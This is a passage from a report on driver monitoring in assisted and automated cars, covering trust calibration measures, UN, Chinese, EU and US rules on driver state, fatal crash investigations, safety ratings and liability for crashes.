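Researchers measure trust calibration in roughly three ways. One is a questionnaire in which drivers rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is dependable". This measures trust but not whether the trust is justified, and a driver who wanted permission to use the system could give the answers needed to get it.

A second approach is to observe reliance, for example how often the driver uses the system, looks away or takes over. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that trust influences how drivers distribute their attention. But boredom, traffic and incoming messages also affect it, so a long look away from the road does not necessarily mean that the driver trusts the car. Conversely, the drivers who crashed on the test track were watching the road but trusted the car too much.

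The third approach compares reliance with what the system can actually do. It needs two error rates:

$$O = P(\text{driver relies} \mid \text{system cannot cope})$$

$$U = P(\text{driver does not rely} \mid \text{system can cope})$$

$O$ measures over-reliance and $U$ measures under-reliance. Suppose that a system can cope with 990 of 1,000 situations. A driver who relies on it every time makes the right choice in 99% of them, but has an over-reliance rate of 100% because he relies on it in all 10 situations it can't cope with. Overall agreement between reliance and ability is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance, which is the dangerous error.

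Only 10 of the 1,000 situations provide evidence about $O$, and each of those 10 could cause a crash. Researchers can safely stage failures in a simulator, but not on a public road. As the system becomes more reliable, it takes longer to learn whether a driver relies on it too much.

A car could instead check whether the driver becomes more attentive as conditions get harder. If the car's map shows roadworks ahead, for example, a well-calibrated driver should look up and prepare to steer. Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, describes related work by Zhao and Gershon at MIT, who studied records of everyday driving. They found measurable changes in the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings several seconds before the driver hands over control or takes it back. This suggests a car might predict whether a driver will take over in time.

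Predicting whether a driver will take over is different from judging whether the takeover is necessary, and a car that misjudges its own limits can't make that judgment. A car could reasonably require the driver to look up before roadworks as a condition of operation, but not to have well-calibrated trust.

### Why one check is not enough

Using the system changes the operator's state that a check is supposed to measure, both within a single trip and over weeks. A driver who is careful in the first week may be eating breakfast at the wheel by the fourth. In group A of the Volvo trial, a check based on the first two weeks would have shown that drivers were less distracted with automation than without it, but this was no longer true in the next two weeks.

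Repeating the same check does not fully solve this, because drivers also adapt to the check. In the first week of the Tesla study, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders began, so most reminders were wrong about the driver's hands. By the fourth week this had fallen to 43%, so most reminders were right. A manufacturer that used data from new drivers to decide how the system responds would therefore be too lenient with experienced ones.

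Software updates can make an earlier check outdated even if the driver hasn't changed. During the Tesla study, the cars ran 12 software versions. If an update allows a car to steer through curves where it used to switch off, a driver who has learned to take over there may trust it too little. If the update introduces a new weakness, the same driver may trust it too much. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) warns that changes in drivers' habits and in the automation can combine to produce unforeseen behaviour, which a short experiment cannot capture.

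Drivers' understanding of the system needs checking after the first few weeks of use and after any update that changes what the system can do. Manufacturers should also retest their attention thresholds on experienced users, since first-time users may behave unusually well.

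## Which rules already stop a system from acting when the driver is unfit?

UN and Chinese rules already require some driving automation to stop the car when the driver doesn't respond, and to stay off if the driver is out of the seat or unbelted. The EU's drowsiness and distraction rules require only a warning. A US law would go further by restricting driving itself, not just automation, but the regulator missed the deadline for the rule that would put it into effect.

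Most of these rules test whether a driver responds, which is easier to check than whether the driver is fit. A driver who has just woken up may satisfy them by grabbing the wheel in time.

### UN Regulation 157: is the driver available?

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving at Level 3. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

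The regulation works as a sequence:

1. The system may start only if the driver switches it on deliberately, is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over. The road, the surroundings, the system's self-check and its data recorder must also be in order.
2. While it drives, the system looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of the driver's controls. At least two separate signs must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds.
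3. If they haven't, the system gives a distinctive warning at once. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the request comes without the 15-second wait.
4. The request becomes more insistent within four seconds. The car's screens also stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
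5. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The driver then has to restart the car before using the system again.

The system can therefore start and keep running only while the driver is available, and it must respond in a fixed way if the driver becomes unavailable. No other rule in force makes a system's operation depend so completely on a person's state.

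These timings allow a long delay, however. A driver who falls asleep just after blinking and shifting in the seat could go 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the takeover request and another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system is still driving during that time, which reduces the danger, but if in the first 30 seconds it met a situation it couldn't handle, its takeover request would go to a sleeping driver.

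"Available" is also a low standard. Someone absorbed in a film counts as available, which is reasonable at Level 3. Someone who is exhausted but still blinking and moving also counts, because the regulation doesn't set a limit on drowsiness. The manufacturer chooses which signs of availability to use and has to justify the choice to the approval authority.

The regulation requires more when the driver takes over. If the driver responds to the request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. That should detect a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not necessarily one who has just woken up. In Tomzig and colleagues' experiment, people woken from deeper sleep made more errors even with 30 seconds to take over. Under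 Regulation 157, a sleeping driver might get 25 seconds of warnings, and if they respond only at the end, the system hands over the car without giving them time to recover.

### China's Level 3 standard and the law that may stand behind it

China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules, the standard covers activation, driving, exit, interaction with the user, and user information and training. For Level 3 systems, it also covers monitoring of the user's ability to take over. The overall benchmark is that a system should be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. China's industry ministry says the standard includes all the core technical requirements of UN Global Technical Regulation 26, the companion to the new UN regulation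 on automated driving systems.

Monitoring a driver's "ability to take over" could require more than checking that the driver is available, as UN Regulation 157 defines it. A driver who is awake but very drowsy meets that definition, yet is arguably unable to take over safely. The practical difference depends on the signs and thresholds that manufacturers and test laboratories use.

In August 2026 China's legislature published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises Article 96 of the draft as requiring manufacturers and importers to ensure that nobody can activate the automation outside its design operating conditions. Under Chinese standards, those conditions include the state of the driver and occupants. If the draft became law, a manufacturer that declared its system doesn't work with a drowsy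 driver could be breaking the law, as well as failing to meet its own specification, if the system started for one.

This would give a declared driver condition real force, but it would also give manufacturers another reason to declare few such conditions. However, Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automation is active, which would give that company some reason not to let the automation start when the driver can't take over. This incentive may be weak, because many violations, such as speeding, have nothing to do with the driver's state.

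The draft applies only to systems that perform the whole driving task. It treats a car with driver assistance as an ordinary car. Any requirement that the driver be fit before a Level 2 system acts, which is where the driver's state matters most, therefore has to come from the technical standards.

### UN Regulation 171: hands and eyes at Level 2

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are roughly Level 2. The driver remains responsible under the regulation because the system only assists with driving. The UN's vehicle forum issued the regulation in March 2024 and completed a first revision a year later.

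The driver must be in the seat and belted before the system starts, and the system must be able to monitor whether the driver is disengaged. It then checks whether the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road. Within five seconds of the driver looking away, the system must show a request to look back. If the driver doesn't respond, the system escalates to an alert to take control immediately, and finally to a "driver unavailability response", in which it brings the car to a stop. After repeated or prolonged disengagement, the system must also be disabled until the next start.

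The stop is an important difference from older driver assistance, which often switched off when the driver ignored it, leaving nobody steering the car.

Regulation 171 requires more of the driver than Regulation 157 does, as it should, since a Level 2 driver has to notice what the system misses. But it defines the driver's state by where their hands and eyes are. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who watched an obstacle approach and didn't act would meet that standard.

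### China's Level 2 standard

GB 47955-2026, the mandatory Chinese counterpart, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers combined driver assistance systems. According to *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a Beijing News (新京报) report of the ministry's announcement, 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have such a system, and over 30% have one that can follow a navigation route.

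The fullest account of how the standard works is 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), the consultation draft that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology finished in September 2025. The announcement of the final version confirms that it includes requirements on driver-state detection, user notices and user training, and describes the first two as more detailed than those in UN Regulation 171. The figures below come from the draft because the announcement gives no timings or thresholds, and the ministry may have changed some of them.

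#### Before the system starts

Under the draft, the driver must be in the seat and belted, as in the UN rules. The system's means of detecting a disengaged driver must be working, automatic emergency braking must be on, and the data recorder must be ready.

The draft adds a condition that neither UN regulation has. Each time the car is switched on, the system must check, by biometric identification or an account login, whether the person driving has completed training in how to use it, and it must not start if they haven't. The driver must also confirm that they have read and understood the instructions, which must explain what the system can and can't do. The car may accept this confirmation only when stationary, and only through two separate actions, such as a double press. It must ask for the confirmation again at least every 30 days.

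This is the closest any of these rules comes to making skill an operating condition, but it only checks a record. An account login doesn't show who is driving, so a trained driver's partner could use the system on the same account. The draft requires the instructions for cars with several users to cover this risk, for example by reminding the owner to log out before handing over the car. Drivers may also come to give the 30-day confirmation out of habit, as people do when they accept a website's terms. But the repetition fits the evidence that drivers change over their first month, which a single lesson at the dealership can't address.

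#### While the system drives

Above 10 km/h, the system must continuously monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and nobody may turn this monitoring off while the system is active. The table shows the latest time each step may occur.

| What the driver does | First request | More insistent request | Alert to take control at once | Car starts to stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel, gaze not confirmed on the road | 5 s | 15 s | | 25 s |
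| Hands off the wheel, gaze confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | | 30 s |
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |

Manufacturers may design the system to act sooner or skip steps. At 120 km/h, a driver who looks away travels about 167 metres before the system must make its first request, and about 767 metres before the car must begin to stop.

Only the route-following systems must be able to stop the car. When such a system stops the car, it turns on the hazard lights and picks a suitable place, which may be its own lane, the lane to the right or the hard shoulder. If it can suggest or start lane changes in normal driving, it must also be able to change lanes to stop on expressways and urban fast roads. The two simpler kinds of system, which work only on those roads, must keep their strongest warning on for at least 10 seconds.

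The request to look back ends once the driver's eyes have been on the road for 200 milliseconds. So a driver could look away for nearly eight seconds, glance up for a fifth of a second and look away again without triggering the more insistent request. Euro NCAP avoids this by also adding up repeated short glances. The draft has a general requirement to deal with foreseeable misuse, which a strict test laboratory could apply to this pattern, but the timings alone don't prevent it. Drivers in the Tesla study quickly learned the timing of their reminders, so some would probably find this gap.

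#### When the car can't see the driver's eyes

The draft treats a driver who isn't looking differently from a driver whose gaze the system can't measure. If the camera temporarily can't read the eyes, the system must use head position instead. If gaze detection becomes unavailable, the system may not carry out any manoeuvre that takes the car out of its lane. It also may not start such a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about hands or eyes, except to avoid a collision.

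This withdraws permission only in part. When the car has less information about the driver, it may continue the easier task but not the manoeuvres that most need human supervision. For drivers whose faces a camera reads badly, this is much better than a system that doesn't work at all. However, the system can start only if detection is working, and under the draft it is expected to switch off in due course when a starting condition lapses, unless the manufacturer has declared an exception. A driver with an eye condition might therefore still lose the system altogether.

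The acceptance tests don't help such drivers much. They use at least three adults with no defects of the face or eyes, no glasses, hat or mask, and no noticeable facial hair. The manufacturer must separately supply evidence that detection works despite differences in people's features and clothing, but the rules don't require a track test of this.

#### The lockout

The draft bars the system for at least 30 minutes if, because of the driver's disengagement, any of the following happens during one journey:

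- the car has started to stop itself once
- a system that can't stop the car has given its strongest warning for 10 seconds
- the driver has looked away long enough to trigger two alerts to take control at once
- the driver has triggered three of the more insistent hands or eyes requests within any 30 minutes

The system must then prompt the driver to read the instructions, and the counts reset to zero. The lockout applies within the current ignition cycle, and the draft doesn't specify whether a driver could end it early by switching the car off and on again.

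The next version still included some form of lockout. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility* (2026) reports that the April 2026 text prohibits reactivation "for a specified duration" after the car has stopped itself or the driver has exceeded the permitted number of lapses. The article doesn't give the duration, so the 30-minute figure is confirmed only for the September draft.

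A 30-minute lockout is long enough to annoy a driver who was reading messages, which is presumably its purpose. But a driver who was falling asleep is unlikely to be rested when it ends, particularly after spending that time driving manually, which the lockout permits.

#### Fatigue appears only as closed eyes

The draft includes no drowsiness measure such as PERCLOS and sets no threshold for sleepiness. In its tests, a person closes both eyes, with hands on or off the wheel, and the system must respond in time. The system doesn't have to respond to a driver who is fighting sleep with open eyes. It also doesn't have to respond to one who closes them for two or three seconds at a time, because it can wait up to five seconds after the eyes close before making its first request, although Euro NCAP classifies three seconds of closed eyes as sleep.

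The draft also rates the warnings as less critical than the steering. It uses the car industry's safety integrity levels, which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Unintended steering gets a D, while missing or inadequate alerts, including those about the driver's state, get an A or a B. This is defensible because faulty steering can cause a crash by itself, while a missing alert does harm only if the driver is also inattentive. But at Level 2, an attentive driver is the main protection against everything the system doesn't detect.

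#### Why the driver is missing from the list of conditions

The draft defines the operational design condition (ODC) to include the driver's state, but its minimum list of elements that manufacturers must declare omits it. For expressways, the list consists of traffic signs, toll stations, roadworks, ramps, tunnels, vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, the speed range, lane width, time of day and weather. The rules on the driver are in a separate chapter on interaction between the person and the system.

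The draft gives the driver's state its own chapter so that it can require a different response to inattention than to a breach of the system's external limits. When the system detects that it has left those limits, for instance because of heavy rain, it must alert the driver to take control and then withdraw its help in a controlled way. Responding to inattention in the same way would hand the car to someone who isn't paying attention. With a separate chapter, the draft can require the system to keep control and stop the car instead.

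The drawback of this separation is that tiredness isn't on the minimum list of elements the manufacturer has to verify. Adding driver state to the list while keeping a separate response for it would avoid both problems.

### The EU's warnings

Two EU rules cover both ordinary and assisted driving, but they only require warnings and don't stop a system from acting. Drowsiness warnings have been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024. Distraction warnings followed on 7 July 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The French government notice *New cars* (Service-Public, 2026) describes this as a further step in a programme that began in 2022 and made equipment once reserved for certain models compulsory in every new car.

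The drowsiness system works above 70 km/h, without any prior check on the driver, and warns the driver when drowsiness reaches the threshold on the Karolinska scale. The distraction system monitors gaze and warns a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. If the driver ignores either warning, the rules don't require the car to slow down, stop or withdraw any assistance.

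The distraction warning therefore comes before the five-second limit that both Level 2 rules set for the first request to look back at the road if the car is travelling at 50 km/h or more, and after it at lower speeds. At any speed, the warning has far weaker consequences than those under the Level 2 rules, so a false alarm burdens the driver much less.

The EU requires drowsiness detection in every new car but doesn't require the car's automation to respond to it. A car could rate its driver at level 8 on the scale, suggest a break, and keep steering under that driver's supervision. Manufacturers are free to connect the detector to the automation, and the signal is already in the car. The obstacle is accuracy, since a regulator would struggle to defend withdrawing the automation's permission to act based on a detector that had passed only the EU's lenient approval test.

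EU law separately requires automated vehicles to monitor the driver's availability. It exempts fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to monitor. The EU relies on UN Regulation 157 to approve lane keeping systems.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. Through 2025, none of those standards required a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving automation and can press for a recall if it considers a system defective, as it did in 2023 over how Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers engaged. American regulators therefore act on individual models after a pattern of harm has appeared, whereas the UN and Chinese rules set a condition in advance for everybody.

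The exception is the impaired-driving mandate in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. It directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that does at least one of two things:

- It passively monitors the driver's performance to identify accurately whether the driver may be impaired.
- It passively and accurately detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit.

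In either case the car must "prevent or limit" its own operation. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

The Act set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and gave manufacturers two to three years after the rule to comply. NHTSA published an early request for comments in January 2024 but missed the deadline, so manufacturers have no requirement to meet until it issues a final rule.

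The mandate is the only rule here that would stop the person from driving, with or without automation. The UN and Chinese rules withdraw automation but leave the person free to drive. The mandate would therefore also stop an unfit driver who would drive manually after being locked out of automation. But a wrong decision would be more serious. Suppose, as an illustration, that Americans make 500 million car trips a day and the technology wrongly stops one sober driver in 10,000. It would strand about 50,000 people every day, some of them on the way to a hospital.

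It is also unclear which kinds of impairment the mandate would cover. Congress was mainly concerned with drunk driving and didn't define "impaired". The first option could extend to drowsiness, because a sleepy driver's performance also deteriorates, but the second covers only alcohol, so NHTSA could satisfy the Act with a rule that does nothing about tired drivers.

### Which parts of operator state the rules cover

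The rules cover attention best, because cameras and steering-wheel sensors can measure signs of it. For skill, they all rely on an ordinary driving licence, and China also requires training in the system itself. No rule checks whether a driver's trust in the system matches what it can do. China's requirement that drivers read about the system's limits is meant to address this, but the driver in the San Antonio crash already understood the limits of the system in that car.

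| Rule | Attention | Fatigue | Skill | Trust calibration | If the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Availability only | Signs of sleep, such as closed eyes | Not checked | Not checked | Takeover request, then the car stops |
| GB 44721-2026 (Level 3, from July 2027) | Ability to take over | Possibly, as part of ability to take over | Training required | Information and training only | System exit; depends on detailed requirements |
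| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Hands and eyes | Only if it affects hands or gaze | Not checked | Not checked | Escalating alerts, then the car stops |
| GB 47955 (Level 2, September 2025 draft) | Hands and eyes | Closed eyes only | Training record checked before activation | Instructions confirmed every 30 days | Escalating alerts, a stop by route-following systems, and a lockout |
| EU drowsiness warning | Not checked | Yes, above 70 km/h | Not checked | Not checked | Warning only |
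| EU distraction warning | Gaze | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Warning only |
| US impaired-driving mandate (deadline for final rule missed) | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Not covered | The car would have to prevent or limit driving |

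## Have driver monitoring and lockouts reduced risk on the road?

Attention reminders and lockouts change what drivers do, but there is no good evidence yet that they prevent crashes or save lives. The behaviour studies record glances, hands on the wheel and warnings. The crash studies compare cars with and without partial automation, so they can't isolate the effect of monitoring. The only evidence on deaths comes from investigations of individual crashes, including two in which the monitor rated the driver attentive in the last five seconds before the crash.

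### What reminders and lockouts do to behaviour

The month-long Tesla study recorded lockouts in ordinary driving. Its 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. IIHS reports that they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, but in 72 cases they were too slow to stop the warnings from escalating. In 16 of those cases the warnings ran through the whole sequence, so the car slowed to a stop and kept Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

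One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot for a trip evidently didn't keep that driver from being locked out again. Three others had the remaining four, and ten drivers had none. These numbers are too small to show whether lockouts deter most people.

Drivers in the study changed mostly by answering warnings faster, and over the month they spent more of the time around each reminder disengaged. Mueller, who led the study, considers escalating reminders very effective at getting drivers to change their behaviour. The study had no group without reminders, so the drivers might have been even less attentive without them.

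The Volvo trial included a rough test of stronger reminders, because the third group's cars had received an update that strengthened them. That group was the most distracted of the three, but the researchers were by then recruiting only people who did a lot of motorway driving, so the update may still have helped.

Even a real improvement in behaviour might not reduce crashes. IIHS points out that the odds of a crash rise the longer a driver's attention wanders, so shortening long lapses should help. But short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them do little good.

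A better study would randomly assign drivers of the same model to stricter or looser reminders and compare both attention and crashes between the groups. Carmakers could make the assignments with a software update.

### Does partial automation itself prevent crashes?

The clearest evidence that partial automation does not make driving much safer comes from BMW and Nissan cars that have been on the road for several years. IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, found no additional safety benefit from partial automation in these cars. IIHS president David Harkey called it a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats, rather than a safety technology. If partial automation did make driving much safer, even a poorly supervised system might be worth having.

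*Convenience or safety system?* compares Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The figures initially appear to favor the technology.

| Crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, compared with emergency braking alone | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure, compared with lane departure prevention alone | 25% lower | 31% lower |

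The reduction in crashes for cars with ProPILOT Assist was larger on slow residential roads, where drivers would rarely use the system, than on motorways. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one reason, since they were generally better on the cars with ProPILOT Assist. On limited-access roads in the dark, those cars had a 43% lower rate of lane departure crashes.

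Earlier insurance analyses were more favourable. HLDI thought ProPILOT Assist might have reduced losses by encouraging drivers to use adaptive cruise control more. An older analysis of the Tesla Model S, summarised by IIHS, found that adding Autopilot lowered collision claims but had no other insurance benefit.

All these studies use data on which equipment a car has, but not on whether it was on when the car crashed. Miles driven manually could therefore mask a benefit or a harm on the motorway. The studies also don't compare monitoring systems, so they provide no evidence for or against lockouts.

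Official crash reports can't yet show whether driver monitoring and lockouts have reduced risk. American manufacturers must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they don't have to equip their cars to notify them of a crash. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of a second fatal crash, in Philadelphia, a month later, when investigators contacted the company. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that the automation was on in either car. A company with better data links may therefore report more crashes than a competitor, even if its cars are just as safe.

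#### Why deaths are so hard to study

Fatal crashes are too rare for a small trial. Suppose that cars with loose monitoring have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles with the automation on, and that stricter monitoring cuts this by a fifth. (Both figures are illustrative.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of fatal crashes needed in the loosely monitored group is about

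$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1 + 0.8)}{0.2^2} \approx 350.$$

That would take about 70 billion miles in each group. Two million cars that each drove 5,000 miles a year with the automation on would need 14 years to cover the miles for both groups. Researchers will probably have to rely on less serious crashes and near misses, and on detailed investigations of the deaths that occur.

### What the fatal crashes show about monitoring

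#### Tempe, 2018: a camera that nobody was watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber kept the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking switched off during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

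The remaining operator had repeatedly looked at a phone during the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. A camera filmed the operator but didn't trigger any warning. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

This is the strongest case here for making the system's operation depend on the operator's state. Cameras are best at detecting long looks at a phone, and the car could have warned the operator or ended the test at many points that evening before it encountered anyone.

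#### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: two drivers rated attentive

Ford's driver monitor warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In San Antonio, the driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and looked away again after each. The NTSB estimates that the driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, the monitor still rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

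Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances would probably have produced another warning, because it restarts the count only after two seconds of looking at the road. But two warnings had already failed to help the driver. A rule that slowed the car when the driver looked away again soon after the first warning would have been more likely to help, since it could have acted more than 20 seconds before the impact.

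The car also relied on the driver more than its owner could easily have known. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual included general warnings about the system's limits but not this one. Ford told investigators that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to reliably recognise a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

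In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. The driver was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone at 3:16 a.m. The car hit two stationary vehicles and killed two people. The cabin camera's last picture before the crash showed the driver holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded the driver's gaze as on the road and rated the driver attentive with high confidence.

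NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in the same model and asked them to look at a phone held there. The monitor consistently classified them as looking through the windscreen. It was also not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness detector relied on variations in steering, so it worked only while the driver steered.

If Ford had made sobriety a condition for using the automation, the car would have blocked hands-free mode, but a drunk driver would still have been steering manually at 72 mph. Only a limit on driving itself, such as the overdue American rule on impaired driving, would clearly have prevented this crash. A lower speed limit for the automation might also have helped, since the NTSB thinks the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to work at 45 mph.

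In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford's monitor detect accumulated glances and phones in the driver's line of sight. NHTSA, the American regulator, upgraded its own investigation of the system to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. Ford was still amending its answers after August 2025. As of December 2026, it appears that Ford has not issued a recall and NHTSA has not closed the investigation.

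#### Tesla's recall: a lockout was already in place

Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla then introduced a "strike out" rule that could disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored warnings. NHTSA mentioned this change when it closed its investigation of the crash without identifying a defect trend.

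Crashes involving Autopilot continued after the lockout. NHTSA opened another investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

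Nobody knows how many crashes the lockout prevented, so the 13 crashes don't prove it was useless. But in many of these cars the lockout depended on the steering-wheel sensor, which a driver could satisfy while looking at a phone, so the system was allowed to act even when the driver wasn't paying attention. A gaze requirement would probably have caught more of these drivers, though not those who watched the road and expected the car to brake.

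Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Electrek (2024) reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. According to CBT News, the software update also restricted automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were ready to take over. By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) listed 98.8% of the cars as updated.

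Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update worked. It had reports of 20 crashes involving updated cars, and was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.

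NHTSA gave no figure for the miles driven, so the 20 crashes don't show whether the update reduced the crash rate. The camera tests are more informative. They suggest that a driver who blocked the camera faced much the same timing as before. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, but it has upgraded a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which covers about 3.2 million cars. One concern, according to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*, is whether the system warns drivers adequately.

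#### Xiaomi, 2025: a warning that came too late

On 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui, China. The car had been following its navigation route at 116 km/h with driver assistance on. The details come from a log that Xiaomi published, not from an independent investigation.

The log shows one warning about distraction and one about hands off the wheel, the second about eight minutes before the crash. The car then warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier at roughly 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the obstacle warning.

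One second is a fast response compared with those in the takeover experiments, so a stricter test of whether the driver could respond would have changed little. A driver who was watching the road might have noticed the roadworks before the car did, but the log doesn't record where the driver was looking. Lower speeds at roadworks or earlier detection of the closed lane would have been more dependable.

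### How IIHS and Euro NCAP grade the safeguards

Without crash data on monitoring, buyers have to rely on ratings of each system's design. IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024 and graded 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. It checks whether a system monitors both gaze and hands, how quickly the warnings escalate, and whether a driver who ignores them is locked out of the system for the rest of the trip. The tests include holding a phone-shaped object and fitting a weight to the steering wheel.

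Euro NCAP's Assisted Driving grading, which dates from 2020, covers the automation as well as the safeguards. In its original form it gave a car separate scores out of 100 for vehicle assistance ($A$), driver engagement ($E$) and safety backup ($B$), which covers emergencies. The total was

$$\min(A, E) + B.$$

A car therefore earned no credit for any assistance score above its engagement score. In 2020 the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. Its total was 131, the sum of engagement and backup, which earned only a "moderate" grade. Under a simple sum of all three scores, Tesla would have gained points for making the automation smoother, even if the driver then paid less attention.

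Euro NCAP's formula is closer to trust calibration, because it judges the safeguards against what the automation can do. The advantage of IIHS's approach is that good automation can't hide weak safeguards. But according to the NTSB, neither IIHS nor Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, evaluates how well the adaptive cruise control works. Euro NCAP does, and its tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h, which is very close to what happened in San Antonio.

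The American ratings also sometimes disagree about the same car, but the NTSB notes that both organisations rated Ford's system favourably compared with its competitors. However, 11 of 14 systems were graded poor, so a system could compare favourably without being good. IIHS and HLDI could test the ratings by checking whether cars with better safeguards have fewer claims per mile with the automation on.

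### Does a condition on the driver shift the blame?

Carmakers could use a condition on the driver's state to protect themselves from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

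The Tempe crash partly fits. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet the NTSB had also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to deal with complacent operators. The fit is only partial because the operator did control something important, whether to watch the road.

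American civil courts have been less willing to hold the driver solely responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages for the two victims and $200 million in punitive damages.

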